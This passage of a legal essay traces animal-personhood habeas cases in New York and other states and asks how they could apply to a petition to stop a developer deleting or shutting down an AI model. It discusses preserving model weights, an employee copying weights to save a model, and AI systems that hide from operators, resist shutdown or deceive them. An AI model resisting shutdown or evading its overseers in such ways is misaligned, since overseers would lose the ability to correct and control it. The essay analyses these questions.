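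The Nonhuman Rights Project argued in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that moving Tommy might put him beyond the court's power and leave the court with nothing to decide. The group said that money could not make up for his lost liberty and that waiting would not harm Lavery. It had to show that it would probably win, which was the weak point in its case. On this point it cited an 1890 decision in which New York's highest court upheld an injunction despite "very grave doubts" about the plaintiff's case, because the questions were new and difficult. It also cited child custody disputes, and cases in which Southern courts had forbidden masters to sell or remove slaves while a lawsuit over their ownership was pending.

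The court granted the injunction on 9 July 2014, which barred Lavery from taking Tommy out of the state for the rest of the appeal, almost five more months. The New York Supreme Court, Appellate Division's *Decision and Order on Motion* (2014) gives no reasoning and notes only that nobody had filed papers in opposition. The order is therefore a weak precedent. But it did stop an owner from moving his own animal, at the request of a group that claimed no ownership of it, while it was still undecided whether the animal could have any rights.

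### Lavery: no rights without duties

The same court ruled against Tommy on 4 December 2014 in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Lavery*. Peters (2014) wrote for all five judges. She accepted that the lack of precedent for animals did not settle the matter, because habeas corpus is a flexible remedy. But she argued that society grants rights in exchange for an express or implied agreement to accept responsibilities. She cited a legal dictionary that defined a person as an entity with "rights and duties", and noted that companies fit this definition because they can owe duties as well as hold rights. She concluded that it would be inappropriate to give chimpanzees a right to liberty, because they cannot bear legal duties or be held accountable for their actions. She added that the group could ask the legislature for more protection.

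Newborn babies and people with severe dementia can't bear legal duties either, yet New York courts allow habeas corpus for both. In 1996, an appeals court held that the writ was available on a claim that people had taken an elderly woman from her apartment and hidden her from her friends and family. Peters addressed this problem in a footnote, writing that some humans are less able to bear duties than others, but "collectively, human beings possess the unique ability to bear legal responsibility".

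The footnote preserves the baby's rights by changing the test. The court asked whether Tommy himself could bear duties, but for a human who cannot, it asked whether other humans can. A defender of the ruling could say that the baby will grow up to have duties and the patient with dementia once had them, so both take part in an exchange of rights and duties over a whole lifetime. That doesn't cover a child born with brain damage so severe that she will never understand an obligation. Under the court's approach, she has rights because she is human, and if that is the real reason, the discussion of duties explains little about who has rights.

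Wise also attacked the ruling using a distinction drawn by Wesley Hohfeld, an early twentieth-century American legal theorist, between a claim, which someone else has a duty to satisfy, and an immunity, which means that others lack the power to change one's legal position. Wise classed bodily liberty as an immunity and argued that its holder needs no capacity for duties. Hohfeld's scheme seems to help him even if bodily liberty is a claim. The duty that matches a baby's claim to be fed falls on the parents, so the baby can have the claim without owing anyone a duty.

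Wise also noted that prisoners at Guantanamo Bay could seek habeas corpus although they had never been parties to an American social contract. He traced the dictionary's definition to a textbook by the jurist John Salmond, who had actually written "rights or duties". The publisher promised to correct the mistake, but Tommy had already lost. In a later brief, the Nonhuman Rights Project argued that Kiko could bear duties, in case the courts kept the test.

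### The order with a crossed-out title

On 19 March 2015, the group filed again for Hercules and Leo, this time in Manhattan. It admitted it had no new facts. The court assigned the case at random to Justice Barbara Jaffe, who signed an order on 20 April after reading only the group's papers.

The group's lawyers had drafted the order themselves, as is usual in New York, and had titled it both an order to show cause and a writ of habeas corpus. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Order to Show Cause & Writ of Habeas Corpus* (2015), the draft they gave to Jaffe, required the university and its president to come to court and explain why she should not grant the group's request that she release the chimpanzees to a sanctuary if she found their detention unlawful. The draft also covered how the papers would be delivered and when replies were due. It did not require the university to bring the chimpanzees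 to court, release them or even stop experimenting on them.

That afternoon the group announced on its website, in Schneider's *Judge Recognizes Two Chimpanzees as Legal Persons* (2015), that a judge had recognised two chimpanzees as legal persons for the first time in history. The group reasoned that only a person can have a writ of habeas corpus, so Jaffe must have "implicitly determined" that Hercules and Leo were persons. The next day Jaffe crossed out the words "& WRIT OF HABEAS CORPUS", according to the Kimmela Center's *Update on Hercules and Leo Order to Show Cause* (2015). The court also moved the hearing from 6 May to 27 May. Courthouse News' *Tweaked Order Delays Chimps' 'Personhood'* quotes the court's attorney complaining about an "inaccurate press release".

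Wise replied that the two versions differed only in the title, and he was right that both required the university to do the same things. He counted the hearing itself as a victory because no judge had made a custodian appear in his three earlier attempts. PBS's *Chimpanzees Granted Habeas Corpus, a Right Normally Reserved for Humans* reported that the group's executive director, Natalie Prosin, said it would cite the ruling to judges in other places even if it lost the case. In a later petition for elephants in Connecticut, the Nonhuman Rights Project described Jaffe's order as "the equivalent of the writ".

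That description has some merit, because such an order replaces the writ when the petitioner does not want the prisoner brought to court, and the group had not asked for the two chimpanzees to be brought to the Manhattan courtroom. But Jaffe later wrote that she had signed the order "without granting a writ of habeas corpus". She had wanted to hear from both sides, which no earlier judge had done on the main question. The group had persuaded her to sign on the basis that she need not decide about personhood first, so it could hardly claim that her signature had decided the point.

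The university, represented by the state's attorney general, argued that the court had to decide personhood first. In its view, the rules about where to file a habeas petition and about filing twice apply only to persons, so the group could not rely on them until it had shown that chimpanzees qualify. Jaffe decided the procedural questions first anyway. In her decision of 29 July 2015, she held that Manhattan was a proper place to file and that the earlier refusal did not prevent a new petition. She also held that the group could act for the chimpanzees without any substantial relationship to them, because the statute does not restrict who may petition for a prisoner. The university warned of endless lawsuits over zoo animals, farm animals and pets, but she rejected that as a reason to deny relief.

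Jaffe then turned to personhood, and the group lost on that question. She rejected the comparison with slavery, writing that the past treatment of human beings as property was not an appropriate analogy for extending personhood to animals. She had to follow *Lavery* because no higher court with more direct authority over her had decided the question. She denied the petition but added that efforts to win rights for chimpanzees were understandable and that "some day they may even succeed".

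The decision came a hundred days after the order was signed. Around the same time, Stony Brook said it would no longer experiment on Hercules and Leo, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, a legal database that attributes the news to the group. The lawsuit may have influenced the university, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. The chimpanzees went back to the Louisiana research centre that owned them, then moved to a sanctuary in Georgia in 2018.

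### Judge Fahey's doubts

The group also filed new petitions for Tommy and Kiko, and lost again. In 2017, a Manhattan appeals court acknowledged that infants and comatose people have rights without understanding duties, but said these people are still "members of the human community". On 8 May 2018, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, refused to hear the group's appeal, as it had refused the earlier appeals in 2015.

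One of the five judges who took part, Fahey (2018), wrote separately in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Lavery*. He agreed with the refusal because the petitions repeated earlier ones, which the statute allows a judge to turn down. Being free to file again had got Hercules and Leo a hearing, but it also helped keep Tommy and Kiko out of the highest court. Fahey stressed that the refusal did not decide whether their claims were right.

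He thought the lower courts had reasoned badly. Nobody would object to a habeas petition for an infant or for a parent with dementia, he wrote, so an individual can be wronged without being able to bear duties. Without the duty test, he thought, the 2017 ruling rested only on the premise that a chimpanzee is not human. He would have asked whether a chimpanzee has the particular right that habeas corpus protects, which he thought depends on what chimpanzees are like. Nobody had rebutted the experts' evidence on that. He also believed the courts had misread their own precedent about transfers, which in his view allows a prisoner to use habeas corpus to move to a different kind of institution.

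Fahey ended by questioning his own 2015 vote against hearing the first appeals. He wrote that whether or not a chimpanzee is a person, "there is no doubt that it is not merely a thing". No other judge joined the opinion, and it binds no court, but the group could quote a judge on the state's highest court when it later sought the release of Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo.

### What an AI petitioner could borrow

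Third-party filing would be the easiest part of the chimpanzee petitions to copy for an AI. Under Jaffe's reading of the statute, a stranger could petition for a chatbot in New York without the legal relationship that Brunell lacked in Vermont. But other judges would not have to follow her reading, and the stranger would still have to show that the chatbot was a legal person.

The autonomy evidence would be harder to reproduce for an AI. Fahey could call the chimpanzee evidence unrebutted because Tommy's owner had not contested it, but an AI developer would hire its own experts. They could argue that a language model's statements about itself prove less than a chimpanzee recognising itself in a mirror, because the model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing about self-awareness. Chimpanzees also resemble humans in their brains and DNA. An AI petitioner would need experts who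 had tested the model under controlled conditions and examined its internal workings, and much of that work on a closed model would require the developer's help.

An AI system might meet the duties requirement better than Tommy did, because it can read a contract, follow a rule and explain why it broke one. But *Lavery* also requires that a person can be held legally accountable, which is difficult for a system that owns nothing and that no court knows how to punish. An AI that failed the test also could not rely on the footnote about humans.

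Hercules and Leo each had one body in one place, so it was clear what the university was holding and what releasing them would mean. Save the Chimps, a sanctuary in Florida, offered them an island of two to three acres in an artificial lake and had set up a trust to pay for their care. An AI petitioner would have to find a custodian with the computers, money and security to hold the model, and the judge would want to know whether that custodian intended to run it. Merely storing the weights would leave the system suspended in a new location, but if the custodian ran a copy, the developer could still have the original, and there would then be two systems.

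The injunction that kept Tommy in New York avoids these difficulties, because it required his owner, Lavery, only to leave him where he was. A petitioner who feared an AI's deletion could ask for the same kind of order and would have a stronger claim of irreparable harm, since Tommy would have survived a move to Florida. But Lavery left the motion unanswered, and a developer would be unlikely to do so.

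## The petition for Happy the elephant, 2018 to 2022

On 2 October 2018, five months after Judge Fahey published his doubts about the chimpanzee cases, the Nonhuman Rights Project filed a habeas corpus petition for Happy, an Asian elephant at the Bronx Zoo. While the case was pending, a judge's order barred the zoo from moving Happy out of the state for about twenty weeks. The group lost at every level, and New York's highest court ruled against it by five votes to two on 14 June 2022.

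### From Orleans County to the Bronx

Happy had lived at the zoo since 1977. In 2002 two other elephants, Patty and Maxine, attacked her companion Grumpy. Grumpy never recovered, and the zoo euthanised her. Happy's next companion fell ill and died in 2006. From then on, the zoo kept Happy apart from other elephants in an exhibit of about an acre. She was also the first elephant known to recognise herself in a mirror, which made her a suitable choice for a group that based its argument on autonomy.

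The group asked the court to recognize Happy's right to bodily liberty and order her release to a sanctuary. As in the chimpanzee cases, it did not allege that the zoo had broken any welfare law. It filed in Orleans County, in western New York, where the regional appeals court had never decided whether a chimpanzee could be a person. The appeals court that covers the Bronx had ruled in 2017 that a chimpanzee could not.

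A judge in Orleans County signed an order to show cause on 16 November 2018 and held a hearing on 14 December (Stein and Wise, 2021, *Motion for Permission to Appeal*). The zoo asked the judge to dismiss the case or move it, and the case went to the Bronx on 18 January 2019. Justice Alison Tuitt heard argument on four days between August 2019 and January 2020.

### The order that kept Happy in New York

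On 23 September 2019, while waiting for a hearing to begin, Steven Wise asked the zoo's lawyer whether the zoo meant to move Happy out of New York before the case ended. The lawyer said the person who would decide was not in the courtroom. Wise asked again after lunch, and then by email, offering to accept a promise that lasted only until the next hearing on 21 October. On 27 September, the zoo's lawyers replied that they could not agree to "any condition or limitation" on moving her.

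The Nonhuman Rights Project asked Tuitt for a temporary restraining order on 30 September. Under its *Proposed Temporary Restraining Order* (2019), the zoo, its director James Breheny and anyone acting with them or under their control were to be "restrained and enjoined from moving Happy out of the State of New York" until the judge had heard and decided the group's motion for a preliminary injunction. The draft did not require the group to post a bond.

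Tuitt granted the request until the hearing on 21 October, according to a press release of 1 October (Nonhuman Rights Project, 2019). When that hearing ran out of time, she ordered from the bench that "the status quo" continue until she ruled on the preliminary injunction. The group also announced this second order, and Courthouse News reported that the order prevented the zoo from moving Happy out of state.

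On 18 February 2020, Tuitt dismissed the petition and denied the remaining motions "as academic or moot". This ended the protection, and she never decided whether the group deserved the injunction.

Tuitt does not seem to have written down her reasons for either interim order. The group says it argued, as it had for Tommy, that a move would put Happy beyond the reach of New York's courts. Kevin Schneider, who argued the motion, said that Tuitt mainly asked the zoo what harm the order would do, and that the zoo had no good answer. Schneider was on the winning side, but his account is plausible because the zoo insisted that Happy was best off where she was, so an order to leave her there did the zoo little harm.

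There was little evidence that Happy was about to leave. The group had filed a newspaper report, Berger's *Bronx Zoo Plans to End Elephant Exhibit* (2006), with its injunction motion. In the report, the zoo said it would close the exhibit after two of its three elephants died, or perhaps after one. Otherwise, the group relied mainly on the zoo's refusal to make a promise, which the group called a departure from earlier assurances.

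The order in Happy's case is a better precedent for an AI petitioner than the injunction for Tommy, because the zoo's lawyers were there to answer the judge's questions, whereas Tommy's owner had filed nothing. But a trial judge issued it without explanation, and other judges need not follow it. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Court case update and how you can help* (2025) reports that in November 2025 a Pittsburgh judge refused, without giving reasons, to stop a zoo from moving two elephants.

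A petitioner for an AI could follow the group's steps closely. She could ask the developer to promise not to delete a model while the case was pending, present a refusal as evidence of a threat, and invite the judge to ask what harm a short wait would do. The developer could defeat this plan by promising to keep a copy of the weights. If it refused, and the petitioner wanted the model kept running, it could point to the cost and danger of running a large model. If she wanted the model only stored, the developer might do no better than the zoo.

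The terms of Happy's order also fit a ban on deletion better than a ban on shutdown. They kept her within the court's reach, but the zoo could still decide how to house her and could have moved her to another site in New York. An equivalent order for an AI would stop the developer from destroying the weights but not from suspending the system. Tuitt's later phrase, "the status quo", would be much less clear for an AI. Happy had lived in the same zoo for over forty years, but if a developer updates a model every few weeks, the status quo could mean the current version, the public service or the stored weights.

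The group's draft described the irreparable injury as Happy's own, and Tuitt restrained the zoo without first deciding whether Happy was a person who could legally suffer such an injury. In Vermont, by contrast, Judge Richardson asked what Seth Brunell himself stood to lose. A judge who followed Tuitt's approach could temporarily bar anyone from switching off an AI and decide later whether the AI was a person who could be legally injured.

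### Two appeals without protection

Tuitt's final decision, which the zoo's lawyers served with their *Notice of Entry* (Manning, Chen and Rossi 2020), was unusually sympathetic for a ruling against the petitioner. She followed Justice Jaffe in holding that the group could petition on Happy's behalf. She called Happy "more than just a legal thing, or property" and found the arguments for moving her to a sanctuary extremely persuasive. But she ruled against the group because she held that the *Lavery* rulings bound her.

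Five appeals judges unanimously upheld the dismissal on 17 December 2020. The Bronx Zoo (2020) called this a win for common sense and said the group knew nothing about Happy's personality. In January 2021, the group asked the Court of Appeals to take the case. That court had refused to hear the chimpanzee appeals, but it agreed to hear this one and ruled in June 2022.

The case lasted far longer than OpenAI offered GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which was less than two years. But the zoo was under no restraint for the last 28 months. The appeal rulings mention no order to replace Tuitt's, and Happy stayed because the zoo wanted to keep her. An AI petitioner therefore could not count on a long appeal to delay its deletion, because a developer could delete the model on the day a trial judge dismissed the case, unless a higher court quickly issued its own order.

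### Whom the writ protects

Chief Judge DiFiore wrote for the majority in *In the Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. James J. Breheny*. She reasoned first that habeas corpus protects the liberty of humans "because they are humans". She accepted that elephants are intelligent, self-aware and capable of empathy, but held that these abilities were irrelevant because a human doesn't have to prove them to use the writ. She added that animals cannot bear legal duties, individually or collectively.

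Judge Wilson, dissenting, answered that judges had long issued the writ for people who had almost no legal status. In *Lemmon v. People* (1860), his own court upheld the release of eight enslaved people whom Juliet Lemmon had brought to New York on her way from Virginia to Texas. English judges freed Catherine Marsden after her husband locked her in a hayloft, although the common law gave him power over her. Wilson also thought the majority's argument about duties confused those who can confer rights with those who can hold them. People often give rights to animals, even though animals such as elephants can't give rights to anyone.

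DiFiore called the comparison with enslaved people and abused women "odious". Wilson had opened his dissent with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man whom the same zoo exhibited in its monkey house in 1906, but he too warned against equating the suffering of animals with that of enslaved people. He argued that judges had issued the writ for captives even when the law treated them as property. That is true, but everyone in his examples was human, so the examples do not show that the writ extends beyond humans.

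Judge Rivera, who also dissented, found the majority's argument circular. The court had to decide whether the law should recognise an animal's liberty, and in her view the majority had answered by observing that the law recognises only the liberty of humans. DiFiore never really explained why being human matters. The best defence of her rule is probably that judges can apply it easily and that it protects every human, however disabled.

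DiFiore wrote that using habeas corpus to extend personhood "beyond living humans" is not a matter for the courts, and this reasoning applies at least as strongly to an AI as to an elephant. A New York trial judge would therefore have to dismiss a habeas petition for an AI model even if the petitioner had excellent evidence that the model was conscious.

The dissents would be of limited help to an AI. Rivera wrote that any autonomous being should be able to use the writ "regardless of species", but she based the right to be free on both autonomy and the sanctity of the body. Wilson relied on suffering and on how badly a small enclosure suits an animal that evolved to walk for miles. Both excluded domestic animals. Wilson thought that domestication implies confinement, and Rivera noted that people had bred dogs and horses over thousands of years to live alongside humans.

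A developer could say something similar about a language model, since engineers trained it to run on servers and it has never existed anywhere else. The petitioner might reply that captivity can be unfair even to a being made to suit it. The majority also considered the line between wild and domestic animals arbitrary. But the petitioner would be asking the dissenters to go further than they did.

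The group had argued that the law already treats some nonhumans, such as corporations, as persons. DiFiore replied that companies are legal constructs through which humans act, that they bear duties, and that they cannot use habeas corpus anyway because nobody can hold them in custody. Rivera accepted that a company cannot be locked up, but argued that if the law can treat something without a body as a person, it can also let a "corporeal nonhuman animal" challenge its captivity. An AI is somewhere between a company and an animal. It has no body, but its weights are stored on particular machines and its developer controls who can access them. If a legislature gave AI systems the kind of personhood that companies have, they might be able to sue but not to use habeas corpus.

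### Unsettling property and industry

DiFiore also predicted that a ruling for Happy would have an "enormous destabilizing impact on modern society", threatening property rights, farming and medical research, and calling into question pet ownership and the use of service animals. She saw no clear standard for deciding which species qualify, who may speak for them or when a confinement is unjust, and she expected a large number of petitions.

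Wilson found this far-fetched. He considered a hearing for one elephant "about as incremental as one can get". No rush of petitions followed when Lord Mansfield freed James Somerset. In the next year, only two enslaved people gained their freedom in habeas proceedings, both through settlements. Wilson added that judges routinely limit how far a precedent extends. A year earlier, the same court had let a grandmother recover damages for witnessing a child's death, but had not opened such claims to every bystander. Rivera replied that society did not depend on Happy's captivity.

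These answers are fairly convincing for an elephant but much weaker for an AI. A habeas petition in the 1770s required a lawyer, witnesses and a good deal of money, but a chatbot can draft one for each of its users in minutes. A ruling for one model could also affect every company that retires or retrains models, and the petitioner could not reassure the judge that only a few such beings exist.

Wilson proposed a test that could distinguish these cases. The judge would weigh the value of keeping the captive confined, including the value to the captor and to society, against the value of release. He thought the zoo's interest in Happy was low or nonexistent because it had decided in 2006 to acquire no more elephants. A developer might also have little interest in keeping an obsolete, harmless model, but the public would have a strong interest in confining a dangerous one. Rivera noted that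 Happy had committed no crime and had not forfeited her liberty by hurting anyone. That argument would not apply to a system that had broken out of a test environment or deceived its operators.

DiFiore objected that such balancing would depend on each judge's own values, whereas a habeas court should ask only whether the detention is lawful. Wilson answered that judges balance interests every day, for instance when they decide which parent a child should live with. DiFiore's objection is stronger for an AI. Most judges have some idea of what a good life for a child involves, and they can learn a fair amount about elephants from research, but there is no comparable knowledge about language models.

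Wilson would also have made it easy to get a hearing. Because the zoo had moved to dismiss the case, he took the facts in the petition and its supporting affidavits as true and drew every reasonable inference in Happy's favour. He would have sent the case back for a trial judge to weigh the evidence, while Rivera would have ordered Happy's release at once. If New York courts adopted Wilson's approach for AI, a petitioner with a few well-written expert affidavits could get a hearing, and perhaps an interim order, before anyone had tested the experts' claims.

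### Leaving it to the legislature

The majority told those who wanted more protection for animals to take their case to the legislature. DiFiore noted that New York law already punishes cruelty to animals, enforces trusts for pets, lets divorce judges consider a companion animal's best interests, and largely bans the use of elephants in entertainment. She thought a ruling for Happy would displace these laws, which assume that animals are not persons.

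Wilson used the same statutes to argue that animals already hold rights. He also noted that New York's judges had often changed the common law without waiting for a statute. In 1916, for example, Benjamin Cardozo let an injured driver sue the Buick company even though the driver had not bought the car from the company. Wilson wrote that the judges who freed enslaved people could have said that slavery was a matter for legislators, but did not. Rivera also saw changing the common law as the court's job, writing that "the common law is our bailiwick."

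Someone petitioning on behalf of an AI could argue that no comparable welfare laws exist for software, so a judge who ruled for her would not displace any. But without such laws, she would also lack Wilson's best evidence that lawmakers already care about beings like her client. A legislature may also respond by rejecting her position, as Utah's did when it barred legal personhood for both animals and AI.

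DiFiore conceded that New York judges ultimately decide how far habeas corpus reaches, and that the legislature cannot abolish or weaken the writ. A statute against AI personhood might therefore not settle a habeas petition there. If a court extended the writ to AI systems, lawmakers who thought this a dangerous mistake might struggle to reverse it. Judges therefore have reason to be more careful about recognising an AI through habeas corpus than through an ordinary claim that a later statute could take away.

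### An order to keep running is not release

DiFiore also wrote that under New York law, a judge can generally grant habeas corpus only to someone entitled to immediate release. The group admitted that Happy could not safely be released into the city or the wild, and asked for her to be moved to a sanctuary instead. DiFiore took this as an implicit admission that Happy had no right to liberty, because a sanctuary would be another confinement "of slightly different form".

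Wilson replied with eighteenth-century cases about children. In 1724, English judges debated whether they could do more for ten-year-old Frances Howland than set her at liberty, and then gave her to her uncle although she did not want to leave the woman looking after her. Fifty years later, Mansfield sent six-year-old Anne Bissell to a school where both of her parents could visit. Rivera relied on a more recent New York decision, *People ex rel. Dawson v. Smith* (1986), which in her reading lets a prisoner use the writ to move to a different kind of institution. She added that nobody could simply release Happy onto Southern Boulevard, and that it seemed perverse to hold this against Happy when people had made it impossible for her to live freely.

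The dissenters have the stronger argument, at least for a captive that needs care. But even if they are right, their argument does not help someone who wants an AI kept running. Frances and Anne went to new homes, and Happy would have gone to a 2,300-acre sanctuary. An order against shutdown would instead require the company to keep the AI on the same servers and under its control, so it would not release the AI from anything.

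In federal court, a prisoner on death row can use habeas corpus to overturn a death sentence and still remain in prison, so the writ can sometimes save a life without ending custody. But the federal writ mostly applies to government custody, so a New York petition against a private developer would face DiFiore's rule. An injunction in an ordinary lawsuit would be a better option, though the petitioner would still need a legal right that deletion would violate.

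She could also try to make her petition look more like Happy's by asking for more than she wants. If she demanded that the developer give a copy of the weights to a university or an advocacy group, deleting them would make that impossible, so she could ask the judge to forbid deletion while the case is pending. The Nonhuman Rights Project did much the same when it obtained an order keeping Happy in New York so that a court could later send her to Tennessee or California. For an AI, this approach would give someone who only wants the weights preserved a reason to demand that they be handed to a third party, which is far more dangerous.

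## Ape, monkey and elephant cases in other courts

After losing Happy's case in 2022, the Nonhuman Rights Project kept filing habeas corpus petitions in other states, for elephants in Colorado, Hawaii and Pennsylvania and for chimpanzees in Michigan. Every American court that has ruled on these petitions has ruled against the animals. Hawaii's Supreme Court heard the elephant case there in November 2026 and does not appear to have decided it by early December. Judges in Argentina and Ecuador have declared that an orangutan, a chimpanzee and a monkey had rights, though they ordered less than many news reports suggested.

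### Colorado, Michigan and Pennsylvania

The Colorado case concerned Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo, five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Verified Petition for Writ of Habeas Corpus* (2023) relied, as in New York, on expert evidence that elephants are autonomous. A district judge dismissed the petition, and the group appealed directly to the Colorado Supreme Court. At the hearing in October 2024, Justice Melissa Hart wondered whether a ruling for the elephants might one day free people's pets. "How do I know when it stops?" she asked, according to ABC News' *Can an elephant sue to leave a zoo*.

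The court ruled against the elephants by six votes to none on 21 January 2025. According to Colorado Lawyer's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), the court held that the state's habeas statute covers only persons, which excludes animals "no matter how cognitively, psychologically, or socially sophisticated they may be". The elephants therefore had no standing to use the writ. A Colorado judge who applied this reasoning to an AI would reject the petition without needing to consider who may speak for the AI or what experts think of its mind.

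On 17 October 2025, the Michigan Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal of a habeas petition for seven chimpanzees at the DeYoung Family Zoo. The law firm Duane Morris' account of the ruling, *Nonhuman Rights Project Loses Another "Personhood" Case*, notes that the zoo never had to respond to the petition. Neither the state constitution nor the habeas statute defines "person", so the court turned to the common law. It found that English common law had recognised two kinds of persons, human beings and artificial entities such as corporations, and had treated animals as property. The court saw no exception for intelligent animals, and thought such an exception would have "no natural stopping point".

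Being artificial would not put an AI in the court's second category, because no legal act has made it a person.

The Michigan court also rejected the comparison with slavery. It reasoned that slavery was an atrocity because the law allowed people to own persons, so ending it honoured human personhood and did not extend personhood to anything new. That is right about slavery, but it doesn't help a judge decide a case where personhood is in doubt. An advocate for an AI would argue that the law is again treating a person as property, and the judge could not refute that just by citing the AI's legal status as property.

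The Michigan Supreme Court refused to review the case in July 2026. Michigan Advance's *Michigan Supreme Court declines to hear habeas corpus case for chimpanzees* (2026) reports that Justice Elizabeth Welch was the only justice to write a dissent. She would have heard the appeal because the common law and scientific knowledge of animals change over time. The lower court had argued that chimpanzees cannot give up part of their natural liberty in exchange for legal protection, and she criticised it for relying on "questionable applications of social contract theory". The group's lawyer, Jake Davis, called her opinion a landmark, but Welch wanted to explore the question rather than free the chimpanzees, and her opinion, like Judge Fahey's in New York, is not binding.

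Pennsylvania's Superior Court, an appeals court, ruled on a case about five elephants from the Pittsburgh Zoo in a four-page order on 5 October 2026. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, Kunselman (2026) wrote that "[c]hattels have no right to the Great Writ", meaning that movable property has no right to habeas corpus. She adopted trial judge Mary McGinley's ruling, delivered from the bench in February. The order is non-precedential, so other Pennsylvania courts need not follow it.

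McGinley's reasoning was more careful than Kunselman's one-line summary. Pennsylvania's habeas statute allows an application on behalf of "any person" but does not define the term, so she used the general definition for the state's statutes. That definition lists corporations, partnerships, trusts, government bodies and other organisations, along with any "natural person", which she read as a living human being. Elephants were not on the list, and she thought only the legislature should add them.

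AI systems are not on the list either. Someone could set up a company to look after an AI, and the company would be a person under the definition. But that would not make the AI a person, and the developer would still own the weights.

These courts gave the petitions much less of a hearing than Justice Jaffe gave Hercules and Leo or Justice Tuitt gave Happy. In Pennsylvania, the appeals judges cancelled the oral argument. A petition that fails on the first question can still take a long time to end. The Colorado case lasted almost nineteen months, and the ABA Journal quotes the zoo's complaint that it had "wasted valuable time and money" on its defence. As in the later stages of Happy's case, the elephants stayed at the zoo only because the zoo wanted to keep them.

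### Mari and Vaigai in Hawaii

Mari and Vaigai are Asian elephants that India's government sent to the Honolulu Zoo as gifts in 1982 and 1992. They share an exhibit of about an acre and a half. According to the timeline in the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Mari and Vaigai*, the group filed its petition on 31 October 2023, and Judge Gary Chang dismissed it after a 45-minute hearing in January 2024.

Hawaii's Intermediate Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal two years later on three grounds (Hiraoka, 2026, *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. City and County of Honolulu*). The state's habeas statute, chapter 660, applies to "persons", and elephants are not persons in the ordinary meaning of the word. The statute has replaced the older common law writ, so the group could not rely on that writ instead. The common law writ had also applied only to persons.

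Hiraoka cited *State v. LeVasseur* (1980) for the ordinary meaning of "person". In that Hawaii case, a man was prosecuted for theft after he took dolphins from a university laboratory and released them into the sea. He argued that he had chosen the lesser evil. That defence covers acts to avoid harm to oneself or "any other person", and the court held that a dolphin did not qualify. The case may be more relevant to AI than the elephant petitions, because an employee who copied a model's weights to save it from deletion might try the same defence. Under *LeVasseur*, a Hawaii court would probably refuse to count the model as another person.

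Judges Wadsworth and Guidry, the other two members of the panel, agreed with the result but wrote separately on the habeas question. They thought the legislature had clearly limited the writ to persons, though they did not dispute that elephants are intelligent and said they might sympathise with Mari and Vaigai. They added that the state constitution, which restricts when the government may suspend habeas corpus, does not make the writ broader than the legislature has made it. Chief Judge DiFiore had conceded in Happy's case that New York's legislature could not weaken the writ. If the Hawaii judges are right, their legislature has more control over the writ than New York's, and it could keep AI systems out of habeas corpus by leaving the statute as it is.

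The Nonhuman Rights Project, which had already lost in several states, asked the Hawaii Supreme Court to take the case. It quoted a 1968 decision in which the Hawaii court declined to settle important questions by counting how many states had adopted a rule (Nonhuman Rights Project, 2026). It also compared its defeats with those of same-sex couples, who had lost in courts across the country before Hawaii's judges took up their claim in the 1990s. The court agreed in June 2026 to hear the appeal.

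Eugene Fahey, who retired from New York's highest court at the end of 2021, supported the elephants in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (2026). He disclosed that he had voted to hear Happy's appeal but had left the court before the argument. He applied the reasoning of his 2018 opinion to elephants and proposed that the writ should depend on the individual's nature, "particularly their autonomy and capacity for self-determination". On that basis, he thought Mari and Vaigai should at least get a hearing on the merits. The American and Hawaii veterinary associations filed a brief on the other side.

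Fahey's test would be the easiest argument in these cases to extend to software, because it does not mention species or bodies. In Michigan, Davis defined autonomy as "self determined behavior based on freedom of choice". An AI agent that works on a task for days and picks its own steps arguably shows some autonomy in this sense. A developer would answer that training and instructions determined the agent's goals, although a philosopher could say something similar about an elephant's genes and upbringing.

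An AI system that hides from its operators or resists being switched off gives stronger evidence of self-determination than one that follows instructions. If a court considered only autonomy, some of the systems with the strongest case for liberty would therefore be among the most dangerous to release. Judge Wilson's balancing test avoids this problem because it also considers society's interest in confinement.

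The Supreme Court heard the case on 9 November 2026 at Punahou School in Honolulu, before about 500 high-school students. Davis asked the justices to declare the elephants eligible for a hearing at which a judge would decide whether they could go free (Angarone, *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Is Worthy Of Freedom From Captivity*, 2026). Patricia Sendao, for the city, said that the group wanted "a sweeping pronouncement that fundamentally alters our laws regarding animal welfare" (blooloop, *Honolulu Zoo elephants seek legal right to "liberty" in Hawaii Supreme Court*, 2026).

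The Hawaiʻi State Judiciary's *Oral Arguments Schedule* sets out the two questions before the five judges, neither of which mentions AI. The first is whether chapter 660 supersedes the common law writ. If it does not, the second is whether that writ applies to "non-human animals such as Mari and Vaigai".

If the court holds that the statute has replaced the common law, the elephants will probably lose because the statute applies to "persons", and an AI would probably lose for the same reason. If the court instead holds that the common law writ survives but covers only humans, as in New York, a later petitioner for an AI could still ask judges to develop the common law further, which she could not do under a purely statutory rule.

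If the elephants win, they will get a hearing, with no guarantee of release. The ruling would bind only Hawaii's courts, but it would be the first from any state's highest court to let an animal use habeas corpus. It would help an AI petitioner a good deal if the court relied on autonomy alone. If the court relied on how elephants suffer in captivity, the petitioner would still have to prove that software can suffer.

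### Sandra and Cecilia in Argentina

Sandra, an orangutan born in an East German zoo in 1986, lived alone for years in a concrete enclosure at the Buenos Aires Zoo. AFADA, an Argentine association of animal rights lawyers, filed a habeas corpus petition for her in 2014. On 18 December, a federal criminal appeals court called her a "subject of rights" in a very short ruling. Newspapers around the world reported that the court had declared her a nonhuman person and granted her freedom.

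The court rejected the habeas petition and sent the complaint about her treatment to prosecutors in the city of Buenos Aires. The phrase "nonhuman person" came from AFADA's interpretation of the ruling. It is unclear what the court meant by a subject of rights, since it did not list any rights or explain who could enforce them.

AFADA then brought an *amparo*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights. On 21 October 2015, Judge Elena Liberatori called Sandra a nonhuman person but said that Sandra did not have the rights of a human being. Liberatori did not order the zoo to free Sandra. She ordered the city to provide whatever was necessary to preserve Sandra's cognitive abilities, and left a committee of experts to work out how to house her.

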